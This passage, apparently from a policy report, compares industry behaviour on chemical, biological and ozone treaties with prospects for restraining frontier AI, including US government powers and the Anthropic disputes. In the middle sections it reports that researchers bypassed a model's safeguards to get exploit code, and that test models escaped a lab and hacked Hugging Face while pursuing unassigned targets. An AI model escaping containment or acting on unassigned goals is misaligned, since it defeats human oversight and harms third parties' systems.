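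The CMA's president, Frederick Webber, called the protection of confidential business information the industry's top priority. Its companies helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, then tested them in real plants. The resulting rules suited the companies. Senator Joseph Biden told the committee that the rules for the most dangerous chemicals would reach only 11 American facilities, those for the next category fewer than 35, and those for the third about 100. Some 1,800 companies would only have to fill in a short form. Each routine inspection would follow an agreement negotiated with the plant's participation. If another country alleged a violation, American officials would negotiate with the inspectors over which rooms and records the inspectors could see, a procedure called "managed access".

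Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. Former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld had argued that big companies cope easily with regulation and that it keeps smaller competitors out. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, pointed out that the CMA had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. However, *Industry, business support CWC* reports that those members had more than 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals.

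Opponents also questioned the association's motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* raised the possibility of increased sales of dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the senators that this suggestion was shameful.

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The vote was 74 to 26, seven more than the necessary two-thirds. Industry's support deprived opponents of their easiest economic argument, but it is difficult to show that it decided the vote. Former presidents Bush and Ford had also appealed for ratification, and the administration had agreed to require warrants for involuntary searches of businesses, according to Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The negotiators supported 28 of the 33 conditions attached to the resolution, according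 to the Congressional Record. The argument over inspections continued after the vote, and *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that Congress was trying to weaken the verification provisions.

### The drug companies and the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 outlaws biological weapons but has no verification system for checking that its members comply. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The main American drug lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had joined the chemical companies in urging the Senate to approve the CWC, according to the Congressional Record, but it was far more hostile to the biological protocol.

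No PhRMA company was making biological weapons, so once again the ban itself did not threaten sales. According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, the companies worried about losing confidential information and suffering unwarranted damage to their reputations. In 1994 Russian officials had visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement with the United States and Britain. The State Department handled the visit so poorly that the industry became warier of all foreign inspectors.

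Companies would accept an investigation if there was evidence of a violation. They objected to more routine visits, including "clarification visits", which would take place when a country had a question about a facility's declaration. Seachrist reports the industry's complaint that these visits would bring a company the same bad press as a full investigation, and that a knowledgeable inspector might pick up valuable information.

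In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no changes would save it. The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Mahley, the head of the American delegation, said that the draft would put confidential business information at risk, since even the layout of a production line or its total capacity could be revealing. But he mainly argued that the inspections would not work (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

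His most useful point is the comparison with chemistry. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons they are made in a limited number of recognizable plants. Governments can list those plants and visit each one repeatedly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizable biological facility could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would therefore visit a small sample of an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

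People who have studied the rejection disagree about how much the drug companies were to blame. Industry's demands for managed access weakened the proposed inspections, which gave officials another reason to call them ineffective. But the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency also had secret biodefense research to protect. Mahley said that the United States had more national security interests at stake in the protocol than any other participant, because its biodefense program was the most extensive. A government with these concerns might well have rejected the draft even if PhRMA had praised it, but the companies made rejection easier by raising objections that matched what parts of the government already wanted.

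### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty rather than an arms control agreement, but it belongs in the comparison because it restricted, and later phased out, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies were selling in large quantities. CFCs were used to cool refrigerators, make foam and propel aerosol sprays. DuPont sold about $600 million of them a year, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. This was only about 2% of the company's total sales.

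In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile campaigned against regulation. The United States restricted their use in aerosols anyway, while European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result. The uneven rules also left them with idle factories and kept prices flat, after inflation, for more than a decade.

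DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and came out in favor of international limits, a year after British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two of its scientists had modeled the effects of rising production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. One of them also believed that strict domestic regulation was coming unless industry acted first.

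Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a good commercial case for supporting international limits on CFCs. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they would cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. International limits would create a market for them. The new chemicals were hard to make, so DuPont expected less competition and higher margins. Its customers could absorb the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont's support also depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

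The protocol required a 50% cut by about the end of the century. Smith (1998) credits DuPont with lobbying for a quick agreement and then for a stronger one. *Du Pont*, a hostile account from Greenpeace, describes the company as campaigning against effective controls even after the signing. Greenpeace's account seems more accurate for the first months after the signing. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Three weeks later, after an international panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses, the company announced it would phase out CFCs entirely.

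DuPont later described this as a voluntary decision based on the science. Profit alone can't easily explain why the company reversed its position in three weeks, since the economics of substitutes had not changed in that time. But the panel's report also made tighter regulation likely, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, and DuPont had been preparing to leave the CFC business since 1986. The science best explains the timing of the decision, which DuPont could afford because of the substitutes.

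*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues that CFC producers had the most influence, which it calls "technological power", after 1987, when governments were deciding how fast to tighten the Montreal Protocol. Governments never seriously considered running their own research into substitutes, so they relied on the producers to tell them what was feasible. DuPont spent over $30 million on that research in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

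A company that helps create a limit can't be sure how far it will go, and DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Congress taxed its windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

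In these cases, firms accepted limits more readily when the banned product brought in little of their revenue, when they had another product to sell in its place, when the rules also applied to their rivals, and when inspectors could not expose their secrets.

| | Loss of sales | Substitutes | Rivals bound | Secrets protected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | None from the inspections | Not needed | Partly, through American and British offers | Yes | Model agreement in 1971 |
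| Chemical Weapons Convention | Very little | Not needed | Yes, with trade limits on nonmembers | Yes | Senate approval in 1997 |
| BWC protocol | None expected | Not needed | Among members | Not enough for the drug companies | US rejection in 2001 |
| Montreal Protocol | About 2% of DuPont's sales | In development | Yes | Yes, with no forced licensing of substitutes | Treaty in 1987, full phase-out agreed in 1990 |

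Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. But the biological protocol shows that firms may resist a treaty even if it bans none of their products.

Frontier AI fails the revenue condition most clearly. General-purpose models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's advertising revenue puts it closer to DuPont's position, but it too has spent heavily because it expects AI to grow. Reporting duties and safety tests, like the CWC, impose costs without taking away a product. A cap on training, however, would let companies keep selling their existing models but remove the better models whose revenue is supposed to pay for the new data centers.

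Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute. The nearest equivalent might be a model that a regulator has certified as safe, or a narrower system for a particular job. If customers had to buy certified models, a developer with unusually good safety methods could profit from the rule, as DuPont hoped to profit from new coolants. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that would profit from regulation coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The prospect of regulation might still lead AI companies to develop a substitute. DuPont stopped funding its own search in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely, although it already had candidate chemicals by then. Governments would also rely heavily on AI companies to tell them what is technically possible, much as they relied on the CFC producers.

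The condition that rivals be bound too matters at least as much in AI as it did in chemicals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". DuPont had reached a similar conclusion after the American aerosol restrictions. A national law would meet the condition only in part, because it could bind every developer in the United States but not foreign competitors. Companies also have an incentive to call for universal rules when they think nobody will adopt them, since they give up very little by doing so.

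On secrecy, frontier AI falls somewhere between chemistry and biology. Inspectors could draw up a fairly complete list of the few data centers large enough for frontier training, but they might see things there that are more sensitive than anything in a chemical plant. Someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself, which is more useful to a competitor than knowing a factory's capacity. The safeguards rule that lets inspectors read sensitive designs on site would help. So would the chip checks that Belfield describes, because they reveal so little about what a company is training.

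## What can Washington make an AI company do?

An American promise of restraint would mean little unless the government could make American companies keep it. Congress has not passed a law giving officials direct authority over frontier models, so they have used laws written for arms production, exports and military purchasing. In 2026 they tried several of these laws on Anthropic, with mixed results.

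### The available powers

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes government control as a scale from visibility to ownership. Visibility means that companies report what they are building and let officials test it. Under conditional permission, officials have a say in who may use a model and when. Under operational integration, agencies rely on a company's models for their own work, and the company runs classified projects and secure facilities for them. Soft nationalization means that the state gains increasing control over access, release and use of a company's models while the company stays privately owned.

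| Power | Legal basis | Main limit | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Contract terms | A company can turn down the contract | Operational integration |
| Defense Production Act | Statute of 1950 | Suited to securing supplies, not to stopping work | Visibility; operational integration |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Aimed at foreign access, and may not cover remote use | Conditional permission |
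| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement statutes | Costs a company business but cannot stop its work | Pressure toward operational integration |
| Classified work | Contracts and security clearances | The company has to agree | Operational integration |
| Equity stake | A negotiated purchase, as with Intel | A minority stake may bring little control | Ownership |
| New statute | An act of Congress | Needs votes and, normally, the president's signature | Any |

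The Defense Production Act mainly helps the government get more from a company, by letting it put its own orders ahead of other customers', so it would be an odd basis for telling a company to train less. Biden also used it as the legal basis for the reporting duty in his 2023 executive order.

Classified work gives officials a close view of a company's models. It also gives both sides reasons to keep working together, because the company invests in clearances and secure facilities and the agency builds its operations around the product.

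Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies in early June 2026, and his administration had already bought a stake in the chip maker Intel. A full takeover would be much harder. The Cairo Review predicts disputes over pay, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and the Constitution that the government could not resolve quickly.

Unlike the government's other powers, a new statute could set the same rules for every developer and cover training as well as release. The bills now in Congress take this approach.

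### The dispute over military use

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to the government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". In its court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replied that a vendor should not decide how the military uses a tool it has acquired.

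On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). He issued formal notices on March 4 under two separate statutes, so two courts later ruled on what looks like a single decision. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

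The designation rested on poor information, according to Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco, who ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. An internal Pentagon memorandum had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Officials also argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to models inside national security systems, but Lin found that it had no such access. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, according to her order, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology days before the designation. It is hard to believe, given that proposal, that he considered the company both a likely saboteur and an essential supplier.

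The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently under the other statute on September 25, in a 2–1 decision. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. It accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of defense work but does not bar the company from working with the rest of the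 government.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20 the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take it because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

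Neither side has given way on the last two limits. If the appeals ruling stands, any developer, not just Anthropic, could lose its defense business for building safety limits into a model. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove a company's restrictions, which is the opposite of what a policy of restraint would need.

### The voluntary order of June 2

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 on government access to new AI models, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. After Trump heard from the industry,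 the officials who had drafted the 90-day limit gave way, and the signed order allows up to 30 days (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and related work. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*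 (2026).

The order's rejection of licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to demand a license.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

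At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

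Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no technical details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

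The government has said much less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of export controls, testified about the decision in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing center. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both its original safeguards and its new ones and found them extraordinarily strong. Neither account makes clear whether CAISI had tested them before Lutnick sent the letter.

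Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a license to export something. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. Members of Congress had already asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology.

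A more basic legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user types a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the source code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument is probably that access allows distillation, in which a foreign developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the replies. But the rule on releases inside the country exempts finished software, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code. The essay therefore doubts that the possibility of distillation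 is enough to make access a release.

A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, which might have given officials a stronger legal basis to act, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. A legal technology company sued over the Fable directive on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to settle the question.

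The first talks ended on June 15 without a deal, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

Anthropic made most of the concessions. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, significant computing power, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Commerce gave up the license requirement but kept the option of imposing another. Kessler told Congress that companies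 now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route. The June order is therefore less voluntary in practice than its text suggests.

The episode is the strongest evidence that Washington can quickly stop the release of a model, but weaker evidence of a general power to restrain AI. The controls applied to foreign nationals, so a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept selling to Americans. The letter also did not forbid Anthropic from training a more capable successor.

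### What the agencies want

The Pentagon and the NSA have the clearest interest in more capable models. According to the Cairo Review, reports in early June suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Pentagon wanted Claude with fewer restrictions. These agencies also want control, mainly over who else gets the models and whether a supplier can refuse them.

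Commerce comes closest to advocating limits, though not consistently. Its export bureau used the toughest measure of the year, yet Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". CAISI has an institutional reason to favor testing, because testing is its job, but its position inside the government seems weak. Commerce published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluations, then soon took it down.

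The White House mostly wants the industry to grow. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. None of them is from the Commerce Department, which has both the export powers and the testing center.

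Clayton summed up his priority by saying, "The risk of not being first is high." The group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also examine how agencies learn about breaches and other AI incidents and how they could respond better under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. In early December it met the companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord, and they set dates for hiring auditors and convening an oversight committee (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The Justice Department set up a separate task force in November to target foreign agents and fraud rather than the companies' development work, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task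 Force* (2026).

Sagan's account of nuclear actors only partly fits American AI. His state scientists needed military sponsors, whereas American AI researchers mostly work for companies that already have investors and customers. The military comes in later, as a buyer of existing products. The coalition for more capable AI is therefore sturdier than India's nuclear coalition, since it would survive the loss of its official sponsors.

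Sagan's point about who controls information applies better to AI. CAISI could give officials an independent assessment of what a model can do, much as Shastri's alternative cost estimate helped him resist Bhabha. But CAISI needs the companies to supply the models, and Anthropic's June commitments suggest that government testers could also use Anthropic's staff and computers.

The NSA has a conflict of interest much like the old Atomic Energy Commission's. It decides which models deserve special scrutiny while apparently using one of them for its own operations. An NSA director may be reluctant to recommend a long delay for a model his analysts are waiting to use.

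### What companies can hold back

Expert staff are probably the companies' greatest asset in a confrontation. The government could seize computers and weights, but it could not easily make researchers stay and work well for it. The Cairo Review mentions that employee revolts against defense work might push officials toward stronger measures, and those measures could easily make more people leave.

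Companies' knowledge of their own models also gives them leverage. Anthropic, rather than Commerce, built the filter that ended the dispute over Fable 5. The dispute started with a finding from Amazon, which shows that a cloud provider with its own commercial interests can influence which models officials worry about. The Cairo Review suggests that such providers may become a kind of regulator.

The state's dependence on these products gives the companies further protection. Judge Lin noted that the government kept discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work while defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The companies also control much of the computing power through their data centers and long-term contracts for chips and electricity.

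But the government depends on the industry more than on any one company. The Pentagon could start removing Claude because other developers, including OpenAI, wanted defense work. Companies also need Washington's help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. Anthropic could defend its two limits in court for months, but it obeyed the Fable directive within hours because the penalties were immediate and a lawsuit would have been slow.

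### Does soft nationalization make restraint easier?

The argument for testing models before release is that the government is less likely to learn of a dangerous one too late and can build up the staff and procedures to act. Companies used to consulting officials before a launch might also find a formal licensing system less of a shock. The Cairo Review reports that some AI executives already feel obliged to offer early access. It expects disputes like the one over Fable 5 to lead to clearer authority and mandatory reporting.

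This argument is persuasive for restraint on release, which depends mainly on the government seeing what companies are doing and attaching conditions to its permission. It is much less persuasive for a cap or a pause on training, because once agencies use frontier models for spying, defense and planning, a pause delays their own next tool. If the government also held shares in the companies, a pause would reduce the value of its investment.

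When Commerce lifted the Fable controls, selected organizations got Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the aim is to put powerful tools in trusted hands. It also suggests that soft nationalization is likely to produce tighter limits on who may use the best models while the companies go on building better ones. Some customers may switch to models that Washington cannot turn off, particularly openly published Chinese ones, and supporters of rapid development could then cite that loss as a reason to go faster.

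Nuclear history does not suggest that more state control would fix this, since Truman had a complete government monopoly when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

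## Which companies and investors oppose restraint, and which support it?

Pressure from technology executives helped weaken Trump's June order on frontier models. By September, however, the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that development should slow. Theories of interest groups, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, help explain both events.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

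In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake usually organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Lobbying is worth paying for if the value of the result, multiplied by the change in its probability, is greater than the cost. A company that would lose $10 billion under a cap on training could justify spending nearly $10 million to make the cap 0.1 percentage points less likely. A citizen who values the cap's safety benefits at $100 could justify spending $1 only if it made the cap more than one percentage point more likely. She would also get the same protection if other people lobbied for the cap instead.

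The political scientist James Q. Wilson added that the politics of a policy depend on how it distributes costs and benefits. The costs of restraint on frontier AI fall mostly on a few companies and their investors, while everyone shares in any added safety. Wilson thought such a policy can still pass if a political entrepreneur, such as a legislator or campaigner, mobilizes the public, often after a scandal or an accident. If some companies also expect to gain from the policy, organized groups fight each other over its details.

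Some companies gain from regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek it because the state can keep out new competitors and hold back substitute products. His work became a basis for theories of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that these companies do best with allies who have a moral argument. In his example, Baptists made the moral case for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, which also gave bootleggers a day without legal competition. DuPont and environmentalists formed a similar alliance over CFCs.

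### What each kind of company should want

A limit's effect on a developer depends on how far ahead that developer is. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and gives followers time to catch up. A limit on the rate of improvement, if it applies equally to everyone, preserves the leader's advantage. A leading developer that had to accept some limit would therefore prefer one on pace, while its followers would prefer a ceiling.

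| Type of company | Could gain from | Would lose from |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Tests they already run; equal limits on pace | A ceiling or a pause |
| Followers | A ceiling that only the leaders have reached | Equal limits on pace |
| Open-weight developers | Exemptions for published models | Controls that continue after release |
| Chip makers | Rules that require new security features in chips | Caps on training compute; export controls |
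| Cloud providers | A role in monitoring large training runs | Caps on training compute; limits on data centers |
| Venture investors | Rules that bind only the largest developers | Compliance costs for start-ups; limits on open models |

Controls after release are especially burdensome for open-weight developers, because anyone can download their models. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 after releasing it, but an open-weight developer could not withdraw a model that others had already downloaded. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July, prominent industry figures joined in defending open-weight models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace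 AI* in The Indian Express.

Nvidia has behaved much as this account would predict for a chip maker. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues report. Members of Congress now want to use the annual defense bill to tighten chip controls. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports that bill and two related ones, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Each company's position matches its interest, since Nvidia would lose customers under the controls and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would be held back.

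Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier and that other developers will struggle to catch up. Meta is one of those developers, and limiting every company's pace equally would have kept it behind. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

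Elon Musk, who runs xAI, seems to be an exception, since he answered Amodei's call for slower development by posting "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not outline a specific policy, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI had sued over Colorado's AI law. The lawsuit is better evidence of xAI's interests than the post, because it cost money and targeted an actual rule.

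Cloud providers are harder to classify because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build models or own stakes in developers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new international standards body for AI models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, as did Altman and Musk. A standards body would be a small burden on all of them compared with a cap on compute.

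OpenAI's public position has changed the most. In a 2025 submission to the government, it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). National rules could also benefit OpenAI commercially, particularly if they replaced state laws.

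### The July letter and Amodei's essays

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following week, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. The signers feared that companies were close to automating AI research and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

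The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. The signers agreed less than the number of signatures suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

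thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers were asking for preparation, not for a slowdown now. The two companies therefore gave up nothing by endorsing the letter. Its reasoning is still important, because the signers described a collective action problem inside the industry. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, yet none wants to slow down alone.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue targets nobody had assigned them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He thought an extra year or two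 before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's to check its practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, since competitors who jointly delay their products may be restricting competition. This gives companies that want a slowdown a practical reason to ask for regulation.

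Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, the pace of frontier AI development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI with little human help). He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

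### Sincere or self-serving?

Skeptics think Anthropic supports restraint to protect its lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. It has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An equal limit on pace preserves the advantage of whichever company is ahead. According to Alberto, some readers treated the whole essay as marketing for the share sale.

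Some evidence suggests that Amodei's support for AI regulation is sincere. He advocated it in Senate testimony in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic, so his support predates his company's lead. He also takes positions that could cost Anthropic money. He opposes broad federal preemption (a national law or order that overrides state laws), even though a single set of rules would be cheaper to follow. He wants people to be able to sue AI companies for negligence even when the companies have complied with every regulation, and a successful company has more to lose from such lawsuits than a small one.

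The employees' letter is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because many of the signers presumably own shares in their companies and would gain if limits on the pace of AI development helped those companies commercially. But so many employees signed that it is hard to dismiss concern about AI as one executive's sales technique, particularly at Meta, whose chief executive took the other side.

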